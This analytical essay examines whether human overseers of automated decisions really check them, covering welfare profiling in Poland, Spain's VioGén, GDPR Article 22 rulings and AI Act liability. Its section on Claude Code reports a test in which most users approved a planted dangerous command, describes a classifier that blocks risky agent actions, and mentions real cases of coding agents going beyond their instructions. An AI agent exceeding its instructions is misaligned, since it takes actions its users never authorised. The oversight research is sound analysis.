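In 2014 Poland introduced a system that sorted unemployed people into three groups. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, the system used 24 pieces of data, some from an interview in which the clerk had to match each answer to a list. The question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A person's group determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG, a German research institute, about a third of the unemployed were in the last group, for people with serious difficulties such as disability or addiction. In practice, job centres offered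 them little.

Clerks were supposed to have the final say, but early statistics indicate that they rejected the computer's result in just under one case in 100. They mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. These explanations are better evidence of rubber-stamping than the low rejection rate. Practice varied among the country's nearly 350 job centres. In many, the computer's result was effectively the decision, in others staff treated it as one part of a wider assessment, and some clerks adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted.

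In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. These figures make it hard to read 99% agreement as confidence in the computer, although staff can find a system useless without thinking its results are wrong. Poland's audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In 2018 the constitutional court ruled against it on the more formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have specified which data it could use. The government then decided to abolish it by December 2019. Because the remedy was to end the scheme, nobody had to establish which clerks had been careless.

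In Spain, police officers ask a woman who reports domestic violence a series of questions, and a program called VioGén turns her answers into a score, from no risk to extreme risk. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, officers discreetly check on her from time to time if her score is among the lowest, and may give her an alarm button, track the aggressor or guard her house if it is among the highest. A score that is too low is therefore more dangerous than one that is too high. An officer who thinks she is in greater danger can raise the score, but a 2014 study found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases.

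*Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an external audit by Eticas, reports the same 95% and concludes that the decision is effectively left to an algorithm. According to a summary of the audit in the AI Incident Database, officers raised scores less often when they felt overworked. Spain's interior ministry objected, in a news report that the database also carries, that the audit rested on only 31 interviews, compared with more than five million risk evaluations since 2007. That is a fair objection to the finding about overwork, but it weakens the 95% figure less, because the older study also reported it. The ministry had also turned down Eticas's offers of a free audit with access to its data.

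If officers raised 5% of scores throughout, the ministry's number implies that they did so about 250,000 times, so many of them were paying attention to something. That count doesn't show whether they raised the right scores. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well VioGén works. A killing after a low score shows how much harm a mistake can do, but not whether the officer had any sign that the score was wrong. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reported that the government announced a major overhaul in January 2025.

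The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is harder to classify. The tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare allowance, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores by hand. The model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Officials were not told why an application had scored highly, so they could read the file but could not check the basis for the score. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, they lacked epistemic access. The authority also reclaimed a family's whole allowance over small mistakes, such as a missing signature, and for years the courts upheld this. The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. Lower quotas would have helped these parents very little, because officials also needed the reasons behind each score and a law that let them forgive trivial errors.

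### What an override rate can and cannot show

Whether an override rate of 1% is too low depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the welfare office, 2% of flags are wrong, so a perfect overseer would override those and agree with the other 98%. The careful caseworker from the previous section agrees with the software 97.4% of the time, and her colleague who only glances agrees 99.8% of the time, so an auditor would probably suspect both of rubber-stamping.

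An override rate does set an upper limit on how many errors staff caught. Even if every override was justified, they cannot have corrected more errors than they made overrides:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ AI error rate

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Most that staff could catch at 1% overrides (as in Poland) | Most that staff could catch at 5% overrides (as in Spain) |
|---|---|---|
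| 1% | All | All |
| 5% | 20% | All |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% |

A low override rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the system is wrong. If the Polish system put one person in ten in the wrong group, clerks missed at least nine-tenths of its mistakes, but if it was wrong about one person in 100, they could have been flawless. Even a high override rate doesn't prove that staff are checking well, because they may be rejecting correct outputs.

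The most direct way to find the missing error rate is to review a random sample again. Experienced staff would read the files without knowing what the software or the first caseworker had concluded. In a sample of 500 confirmed flags, they should find about two wrong ones if the first caseworker reads carefully and about nine if she glances, assuming they miss none themselves. At 12 minutes a file, this takes 100 hours, so an office would probably do it for a whole team rather than for each person. The reviewers also need information from outside the file, such as from a phone call to the claimant, to catch mistakes caused by an outdated register.

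Time per case is easier to collect, since the software can log when a caseworker opens a file and when she decides. Forty confirmations in a row at 15 seconds each are hard to explain if reading a file takes 12 minutes. Long times are weaker evidence of careful reading, because a file can be open while she is on the phone. The office also has to look at the spread of times, because the average can mislead. A caseworker who reads 33 files in full and glances at 27 can average seven minutes per file, the same as one who spends seven minutes on every file.

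The third kind of evidence is how often she overrides known errors in test cases like those described earlier. Together, the three kinds of evidence can distinguish between different causes of a low override rate. If the second review finds few errors, the low rate is a good sign. If it finds many and she decided in seconds, she was rubber-stamping. If it finds many but she took her time and caught the errors in the test cases, the files probably lack something she needs, and the office should improve the data before it questions her diligence.

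### Approval fatigue with AI agents

Software developers who work with AI agents make smaller decisions than caseworkers, but far more of them. In its manual mode, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asks the user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but says most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands. As in the Polish case, the approval rate alone doesn't show whether people are rubber-stamping, since a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

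The company also found that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code submits for approval, so they are willing to disagree with it. People may look at a plan more closely than a permission request because it is a larger and rarer decision. But they may also reject a plan simply because they want something different, which has little to do with catching dangerous mistakes.

The stronger evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Because the command was known to be dangerous, the low refusal rate cannot be explained by the AI being right.

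The study probably overstates how careless developers are at work. The testers used an environment set up for the study, where destroying a database would not have harmed them, whereas developers have a reason to protect their own projects. The fall over the session may also be partly due to selection, because people who click quickly get through more requests, and the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start. Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was changing a product it sells, so outside researchers have good reason to want a replication. But even a catch rate two or three times higher would let most of the dangerous commands through.

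The number of requests makes this unsurprising. Anthropic says that permission requests require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. At one minute each, 200 requests would take three hours and 20 minutes, almost half of a seven-hour day. Many users have responded by giving up the check, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests altogether.

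In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated classifier the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. It examines the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The classifier stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic concedes that the change is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually examines every action, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

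This approach uses software to sort actions by risk. The human has fewer decisions to make and better reasons to take each one seriously, but nobody reviews a dangerous action that the classifier mislabels as safe.

### Sign-off on AI-assisted code at Amazon

After a series of outages on Amazon's shopping site in March 2026, the Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the report as fact. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. It says that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed wrong advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Rogelberg (2026) gives both accounts in *Proceed with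 caution*.

NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a slightly different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change to these systems and get two people to review it before it went live. This is compatible with Amazon's denial if the rule depended on which system a change affected, not on whether anyone used AI to make it. After a separate incident in its cloud business, Amazon itself confirmed that it had introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems.

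Reviewers need enough time to check the work they sign off. Suppose a senior engineer reviews the work of five colleagues who each make four changes a day, and a proper review takes 20 minutes. She needs 400 minutes of her 420-minute working day. If AI tools help her colleagues make 25% more changes, which is about the increase Anthropic reports among business users of its auto mode, she needs 500 minutes. She then has to either delay her colleagues or approve some changes without reading them properly.

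Amazon also cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Many of these people were managers rather than senior engineers, so we can't tell from the cuts how much reviewing time Amazon lost. But PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code* reasonably points out that extra sign-off adds to the work of a much smaller workforce.

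*Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times opinion piece carried by The Straits Times, uses the reported rule to argue that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none. Michigan fits that view poorly, because the state found a much higher error rate in the findings made without any human involvement. The argument is more convincing when applied to decisions about adopting a system, where it matches Green's point that an oversight requirement can make a faulty system look safe enough to use.

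### Comparing the remedies

An office with 60 flags a day for each caseworker can respond in several ways. The figures below use the earlier example, in which 20 of every 1,000 flags are wrong.

| Response | Caseworkers, if the office now has seven | Wrong flags caught, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the quota of 60 | 7 | About 10 |
| Lower the quota to 35 and hire | 12 | 16 |
| Read a random 35 of every 60 and confirm the rest unread | 7 | About 9 |
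| Read the riskier half in full and glance at the rest | 7 | About 13 |

Lowering the quota catches the most errors but is also the most expensive option. It assumes that people will spend the extra minutes reading, which they may have little reason to do. Polish clerks lacked time but also feared their supervisors, and a smaller caseload would not have removed that fear. If the office lowers the quota without hiring, the remaining 25 flags pile up every day. It then has to continue those payments until someone reads the file, or claimants will be harmed by the backlog instead of by the software.

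Random sampling catches no more errors than rushing does, but it produces a reliable error rate and shows which files nobody has read. It works well for decisions the office can easily reverse. It is a poor fit for VioGén, because a woman whose file is outside the sample may be in danger that night. Confirming a benefit flag without reading the file may also fail the legal test for meaningful human involvement, which the next section discusses.

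Sorting by risk does better with the same staff, but the result in the table rests on the assumption that the riskier half contains 80% of the wrong flags. If it contains only half of them, the advantage disappears, so the benefit depends on what the office sorts by. The software's own score is a poor guide when the score is what the overseer has to check. In Spain, an officer who concentrated on the highest scores would never find the woman whose score was too low. The office would do better to sort by the kinds of record that have proved wrong in past reviews and by the harm a mistake would do. Reading 30 files and glancing at 30 takes 390 minutes, which leaves the caseworker time to read two of the apparently safe files in full each day. She should pick them at random, because these checks are the office's only way to notice if errors start to appear among the files it considers safe.

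Sometimes the better choice is not to use the system, or not to let its output trigger anything serious. Suppose, as before, that stopping a real fraud saves €5,000 and wrongly stopping a payment does €10,000 of harm. Leaving aside staff time and wrong rejections, the average value of a flag is:

| Share of flags that are wrong | If staff confirm everything unread | If staff read every file carefully |
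|---|---|---|
| 2% | €4,700 | €4,860 |
| 47.5% (overturned findings with some human involvement in Michigan) | −€2,125 | €1,675 |
| 93% (fully automated findings in Michigan) | −€8,950 | −€1,510 |

When caseworkers confirm flags without reading them, the system does more harm than good once over a third of the flags are wrong. Careful reading raises that limit to about 71%, so with an error rate like the one in the second row, the system is worth having only if the office can pay for the reading. If 93% of the flags are wrong, even caseworkers who catch four out of five mistakes would wrongly stop so many payments that the office would do less harm by switching the software off.

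## Judging whether human involvement is more than a token

An office whose caseworkers confirm flags without reading them may be breaking data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The restriction binds the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, which in the running example is the welfare office. Article 22 has applied since 2018, while the AI Act's articles on human oversight do not apply yet.

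### What Article 22 covers

Three conditions must all hold. There must be a decision about a person, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for that person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The standard interpretation of Article 22 comes from *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), by the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body of European data protection authorities. A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a social benefit that the law grants. Stopping a claimant's payment therefore qualifies. A decision about someone's access to credit, healthcare, education or a job may have a similarly significant effect. An advertisement for a fashion shop normally would not, but cutting a customer's credit card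 limit because of how her neighbours repay their debts might.

The Working Party rejects a literal reading of "solely", which would allow a controller to escape Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm" on every case. In its view, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result. To count as human involvement, oversight must be meaningful and not "just a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

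The guidelines set no minimum time per case or minimum override rate, and they do not bind courts. But they ask controllers assessing a system's data protection risks to record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. An office that does this before it starts using the software has to decide what role its caseworkers will have.

### Why a controller benefits from having a human in the process

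A controller may make a solely automated decision with significant effects only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The welfare office has no contract with claimants, and people who depend on a payment can hardly refuse consent freely, so the office would need a law. The GDPR's preamble mentions monitoring fraud and tax evasion as a purpose such a law could authorise, provided that it also protects the people concerned.

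When an exception applies, the controller must let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It can use sensitive data, such as health records, only in limited circumstances. It must also tell people that it makes automated decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

A controller that can cite a human reviewer needs no exception under Article 22 and avoids the duties specific to that article. It may also avoid having to explain the logic behind its decisions. Metikoš (2023) notes that it is unclear whether the right to this information covers every kind of automated decision-making or only decisions under Article 22. If it covers only Article 22 decisions, an office whose caseworker spends a few seconds on each flag would not have to explain the software to anyone, as long as a court accepted that she was meaningfully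 involved.

The rest of the GDPR, including its rules on accuracy and fairness, still applies when a person makes a decision with the help of a profile. A claimant whose file contains an outdated address can ask the office to correct it, whether a person or an automated system made the decision.

### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

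The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The Court therefore held that the score played a "determining role" and that calculating it was itself an automated decision under Article 22, at least where the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

The Court's main reason was that the alternative would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can infringe it even if nobody complains. SCHUFA's scores could still be legal if German law provided an exception, although the referring court seriously doubted that it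 did.

The Court reached this result without examining how carefully bank employees read loan applications. If a score has in practice already settled the decision, having an employee at the end of the process does not take the score outside Article 22. A lender therefore has to look at its rules as well as its reviewers, because if its policy is to refuse everyone below a certain score, a reviewer can only check that the score is below the cutoff.

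The judgment is less clear about a reviewer who checks properly and still almost always agrees. The careful caseworker in the earlier example agrees with the software 97.4% of the time because most of its flags are right. Her flags almost always lead to a stopped payment, much as a low SCHUFA score led to a refusal, but she bases her decision on the file and would reject a flag that the file contradicted. The judgment does not discuss such a case, since the referring court had already found that banks relied strongly on the score. An office in this position would need evidence, for example from test cases, of what its caseworkers do when the software is wrong.

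The gap that worried the Court arose partly because one company calculated the score and another used it. A welfare office that runs its own software is the controller for both steps, so it cannot claim that someone else is responsible for the explanation. A national court could still apply the idea of a determining role to the office, but SCHUFA does not settle the point.

### The Uber and Ola rulings of 2023

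In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. One case concerned four Uber drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. This case is useful because Uber did have human reviewers.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the ruling, reports that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to analyse other facts and circumstances as well as the software's information. According to De Clercq, another law firm, both employees had to agree before Uber could deactivate an account. The court of first instance accepted this explanation and found that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

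The Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers, finding that the decisions about them were solely automated. Uber had not explained how its employees had influenced these decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers or let them give their side. Fountain Court Chambers, a set of London barristers, quotes the court's finding that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

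Uber stated that it had held a personal interview with the remaining driver before the deactivation, and nobody disputed this. The court considered it sufficiently plausible that a human had actually intervened. Uber's message to him had also described the behaviour that led to the deactivation, while its messages to the other drivers gave no specific details.

The two courts heard about much the same procedure. The first accepted a description of how reviews were supposed to work, while the Court of Appeal wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed to each driver's case. A controller that relies on human involvement should therefore expect to have to prove it. Uber required two specialists to agree, but without a record of their reasoning it could not show that they had done more than accept the software's suspicion.

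BDK Advokati conclude that people must have a real opportunity to express their views before the controller decides. The ruling supports this less firmly than they suggest. An interview was enough to show human involvement in one case, but that doesn't mean every decision requires one. A loan reviewer might show her influence on a decision by recording that she recalculated the applicant's income from his payslips. Speaking to the person is most valuable when the file lacks the relevant facts, as when a driver took a detour because the road was closed.

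The rulings also covered less visible decisions. Drivers in the Ola case had asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists fraud probability scores, ride assignment, pricing and driver ratings among the practices that met the legal test for automated decisions. The Amsterdam court thus treated a score as a decision about eight months before the SCHUFA judgment.

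Nobody could review every ride assignment as it is made, so a platform has to justify such decisions under one of the exceptions or change how it makes them. In a 2026 collective action, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber's automated pay and ride allocation break Article 22 and that no exception applies. Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, publishes these claims, which no court has yet accepted.

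### The 2026 fine against Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. A French human rights organisation had complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* calls the fine the second-largest so far under the GDPR.

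The decision covered two practices. Uber temporarily suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for suspected fraud, for example because they seemed to have taken unnecessary detours. It also suspended drivers with low customer ratings and, according to the authority, permanently deactivated some of them. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, gives the "complete absence of human intervention" as the reason for the decision. The effects were significant because drivers could not earn money on the platform while their accounts were blocked.

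Uber disputes much of this and has said it will appeal. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one of the practices, so it does not show how many people the suspensions affected.

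Because the authority found no human involvement at all, we can learn more from the fine about when a human should review a decision than about how much involvement is enough. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that the authority's deputy chair said such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". On that view, a careful review afterwards does not make up for an automatic suspension, because the driver has already lost income. The same objection would apply to a welfare office that lets its software pause payments until a caseworker has time to look at them, because a household without savings may be in trouble within days.

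### An ordered test

The guidelines and rulings suggest six questions, though they don't set out a single procedure. Asking the questions in this order can save time, because the first few are quick to answer and a clear failure makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Does the outcome matter enough?** If it has no legal or similarly significant effect on someone, Article 22 does not apply, however little a human contributes.
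2. **Has an earlier score or rule already settled the outcome?** Under SCHUFA, the score can be the decision. The lender's policy and the share of low scores that end in refusal are the best evidence.
3. **Does a person act before the effect begins?** A right to complain later is a safeguard for automated decisions, and does not make them human ones.
4. **Can that person change the outcome?** She needs the authority to disagree and enough competence to know when she should. It counts against the controller if she must get permission to disagree but not to agree.
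5. **Does she consider the relevant data?** She needs access to more than the system's output, and enough time to read it. Where the file cannot answer the question, she needs a way to ask the person concerned.
6. **Can the controller show that her review influences results?** Uber failed here for three of the four drivers. Useful evidence includes reasons that refer to the individual case, overrides that took effect, and results from cases with known errors.

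A controller that fails one of the last five questions should treat the decision as solely automated and look for an exception. Some answers will be matters of degree. For example, a reviewer who reads most of the file has not obviously failed the fifth question, and a court would probably look at what she did not read and why.

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes that Articles 22A–22D have replaced Article 22 in UK law, while the original remains in force in the EU. The UK's 2025 reform made "meaningful human involvement" the statutory test, whereas the Working Party had to derive that test from the word "solely" in Article 22. The questions about timing, authority, information and influence are therefore a reasonable starting point in the UK too, although the Amsterdam rulings and the EU guidelines do not decide British cases.

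### Two reviewers of the same loan refusals

Suppose an online lender uses software that recommends whether to accept or refuse each loan application, and an employee must approve every refusal before the lender sends it. Each file contains the software's score, bank statements, payslips and a note in which the applicant can explain anything unusual. The lender gives the same 1,000 recommended refusals to two reviewers. The first has 40 seconds per case and has never recorded an override, while the second has 15 minutes per case and writes down her reasons.

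The answers to the first three questions are the same for both reviewers. Refusing credit significantly affects the applicant, and the GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Suppose also that the lender has no fixed cut-off score, so approval is possible in every case. Both reviewers act before the refusal goes out.

They also have the same authority on paper. But the first reviewer must handle 90 cases an hour, or one every 40 seconds, which is too little time to read several months of bank statements. She may be able to check that the name on the payslip matches the application, but she will almost certainly not notice if the score is low because the software counted a one-off transfer between the applicant's own accounts as a debt payment. She fails the fifth question because the lender has not given her time to consider the relevant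 data.

Her lack of overrides is further evidence, though its strength depends on the number of cases. Suppose 2% of the recommended refusals are wrong and a careful reviewer would catch 80% of those. She would then override about 1.6% of recommendations. The chance that she would override none of them by luck is:

(1 − 0.016)ⁿ, where n is the number of cases

For 100 cases, the chance of no overrides is about 20%, so a careful reviewer could easily have none on record. The chance falls to about 0.03% for 500 cases and about one in ten million for 1,000. With 1,000 cases, the lender could defend her record only by showing that the software was almost never wrong or that she had made unrecorded overrides. Even then, the 40 seconds would remain a problem.

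The second reviewer handles four cases an hour, so she can read the bank statements, compare them with the score and record what she found. If she writes that she discounted the transfer and approved the loan, the lender has the kind of evidence Uber could not produce. A note explaining why she agreed with a refusal is also useful, provided it mentions something specific to the applicant.

She could still fail even with fifteen minutes and a written reason. She would fail the fourth question if a manager reversed all her approvals, and the sixth if her notes only repeated the score in words. If the lender introduced a rule refusing loans to anyone with a score below 500, she would fail the second question for those applicants, because her reading could no longer change the decision.

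The lender might prefer to keep the first reviewer's pace and rely on the exception for automation that is necessary for entering into a contract. The Working Party accepts that very large numbers of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, and gives the example of a business shortlisting candidates from tens of thousands of job applications. But the controller must show that no effective and less intrusive method exists. A lender whose second reviewer already handles the same refusals carefully would find this harder to argue, unless it could show that it cannot employ enough reviewers to work at her pace.

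Using an exception openly may nonetheless be better for applicants than a token review. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 200 of the 10,000 applicants it turns down each year. It explains that software made the decision and offers a 15-minute human review to anyone who objects. If 30% of those wrongly refused and 10% of the others object (both percentages are invented), the lender carries out 1,040 reviews.

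| Arrangement | Staff time per year | Wrong refusals corrected, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds on every refusal, no overrides | 111 hours | 0 |
| Automated refusals, 15 minutes for each objection | 260 hours | 48 |
| 15 minutes on every refusal | 2,500 hours | 160 |

The second arrangement leaves 152 people wrongly refused, many of whom may not have known they had grounds to object. It still helps more people than the token review and does not mislead them about who made the decision. The comparison would be different for the welfare office, because people who lose their only income may suffer serious harm before anyone reads their objection.

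### What carries over to the AI Act

Much of the evidence that helps with Article 22 would also help a deployer under the AI Act. The first reviewer's 40 seconds would be hard to reconcile with the support that Article 26(2) requires or the effective oversight that Article 14 calls for. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, so the lender may eventually have to justify the same 40 seconds under both laws.

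But a human reviewer has a different legal function under each law. Under the GDPR, meaningful involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. Under the AI Act, it normally leaves the system in the high-risk class, so human oversight is still required. An exception under Article 22 does not remove that requirement either. A lender with explicit consent to automated refusals would still need people who can oversee the software, but they might monitor its results and stop it when something goes wrong instead of reading every application.

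Article 22 is also narrower because it concerns decisions about individuals, so it is little help with a factory robot that might injure someone. Even for loans, the test does not show whether reviewers make good decisions. A reviewer who reads every file and then applies an unlawful rule is still meaningfully involved. The same would have been true of Michigan's staff if they had carefully applied the agency's averaging method.

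The test also does not establish whether a reviewer has any reason to care. Suppose the second reviewer's bonus depends on how few of the lender's customers default. A refused applicant cannot default, so each refusal she overturns puts her bonus at risk. She could write a specific and plausible reason for almost every refusal and still lack what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions. A court might notice if her notes were obviously copied, but Article 22 does not require the lender to change how it pays her.

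The remedies apply to the controller. In the 2023 case, the drivers sued Uber, and nobody had to decide whether the two members of its risk team had been careless. When Uber then failed to give drivers the information that the court had ordered, a court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay them €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). The 2026 fine also fell on Uber. Like the AI Act's fines, such penalties affect the reviewer only through her employer's response.

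That response may expose her to more blame. To prove that its reviews are meaningful, the lender needs records showing that a particular employee had the authority, read the file and made up her own mind. If the refusal later proves wrong, the same records make it look like her mistake. A finding that her involvement was only a token would put responsibility on the lender, so the lender has an interest in overstating her role. The records should therefore include how many cases she had that day, how long she could spend on each and what information she could see.

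## Establishing whether the overseer or the organisation is liable in EU law

If an overseer's decision harms someone, she may face action from a regulator, the injured person, her employer, a prosecutor or a professional body. The AI Act settles little more than whether a regulator can fine her. National law decides most of the rest, so an overseer in France may be protected from a claim that an overseer in Germany would have to answer.

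### Fines under the AI Act

A regulator cannot normally fine an employed overseer under the AI Act. Article 99 requires member states to penalise infringements by "operators", which the amended text set out by Osborne Clarke defines as providers, deployers, product manufacturers, importers, distributors and providers' authorised representatives. The caseworker is none of these, so if she confirms flags without reading the files, a regulator would have to ask what the welfare office did wrong, for instance whether it failed to give her enough time to do the job, and so failed to provide the necessary support under Article 26(2).

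A deployer that breaks Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a lender with a turnover of €2 billion, the ceiling is €60 million. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, so a firm with a turnover of €5 million risks at most €150,000. When setting a fine, the regulator has to consider how serious the infringement was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the deployer had taken. Each member state decides how far regulators can fine its public authorities, so some welfare offices may never face a fine. The rules on fines already apply, but the duties in Article 26 do not, so nobody can yet be fined for breaking them.

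The position is different for self-employed people, because a deployer can also be a natural person. A freelance recruiter who subscribes to a CV-ranking tool and uses it for her clients is both deployer and overseer, so she would have to pay any fine herself. With a turnover of €90,000, she would risk at most €2,700.

A freelancer who checks scans on a hospital's system, under the hospital's rules, is probably not a deployer, because the hospital has authority over the system's use. It is less clear whether an employee is a deployer when she screens applicants with a private AI account her employer doesn't know about. She is acting professionally, so the exemption for personal use doesn't apply, but the Act does not explain when a system is under someone's authority.

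National penalty rules could also apply to some employees. Germany's general law on regulatory offences can extend a business owner's duties to someone the owner has expressly put in charge of them on her own responsibility. A compliance manager who decides how the company meets Article 26 might fit that description. The caseworker fits it much less well, because she checks flags but has no say in who checks them or how much time checkers get.

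### Who answers for automation bias

As worded, the AI Act places the duty to help overseers remain aware of automation bias on providers alone. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) compare this duty with what psychologists know about the causes of the bias. The provider controls the design of the system, the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls the workload, training, working environment and choice of staff, which also affect how readily people accept a machine's output. The bias therefore occurs in the deployer's organisation, partly because of the deployer's own choices, but the Act mentions it only in a provision addressed to the provider.

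Laux and Ruschemeier try to close this gap by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that a deployer must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as it controls the causes. They call this reading possible and plausible. If a court accepted it, the welfare office could not answer a complaint by pointing to a warning in the software company's manual.

Laux and Ruschemeier expect some providers to treat their duty under Article 14 of the AI Act as a notice requirement and only add a paragraph about automation bias to the instructions. They think the law demands more, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. But a provider that takes the duty seriously may overcorrect and design a screen that encourages people to distrust the software. The extra wrong overrides would cost the deployer money and could harm the people whose cases it decides, while the provider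 could show that it had tried to address the bias.

Enforcement would be difficult because awareness of automation bias is a state of mind. One wrong confirmation rarely proves the bias, since the overseer may have missed the error for another reason. Psychologists usually establish the bias with experiments, but recreating the conditions of a real decision for a court case would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on experts who examine how the deployer organised the work, including what information overseers received and the time stamps on their decisions.

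An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been, and people can disagree about that. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from work by Langer and colleagues. A provider of hiring software states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. From ten women and ten men, the software selects three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, although selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The employer may reasonably think the selection was fair. The provider's figure doesn't bind the overseer, because the legal standard is EU non-discrimination law, which has relied more on context than on statistics.

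An overseer who has to defend herself may say that she accepted a wrong flag because the office gave her 60 flags a day and the software was nearly always right. That explanation suggests that the office is at fault, but a single claim doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish it from ordinary carelessness. The timing of her other decisions and those of her colleagues would help. Article 26(6) will require deployers to keep the system's logs under their control for at least six months. Claims for damages can be brought years after the decision, so an overseer who hears of a complaint should ask her employer in writing to preserve the logs.

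### Claims by an injured person

The AI Act creates no general claim for damages. It lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority. Once the high-risk rules apply, a person affected by certain decisions can also demand that the deployer explain the AI system's role. Neither right provides compensation, so an injured person has to rely on national tort law (the law on compensation for wrongful harm) or on a contract. A claim against the manufacturer follows separate rules, which the next section covers.

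Suppose a private clinic uses software that sorts scans by urgency. An employed technician, who earns €3,500 a month, checks each result before the scan joins the queue. She confirms "not urgent" for a scan that shows bleeding, and the delay in treatment causes the patient €50,000 of harm. In Germany, France and the Netherlands, the patient can claim from the clinic, but the three countries differ on whether he can also claim from the technician.

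**Germany** gives employees no general protection against claims by outsiders. Under section 823 of the Civil Code, anyone who negligently injures another person's body or health must pay for the harm, even if she did it at work. The clinic is liable under its contract with the patient, because the law treats its staff's fault as its own. Section 831 also makes the clinic liable in tort for harm its employee causes in the course of work (vicarious liability), unless it proves that it chose and supervised the technician carefully or that the harm would have happened anyway. This defence does not apply to the contract claim.

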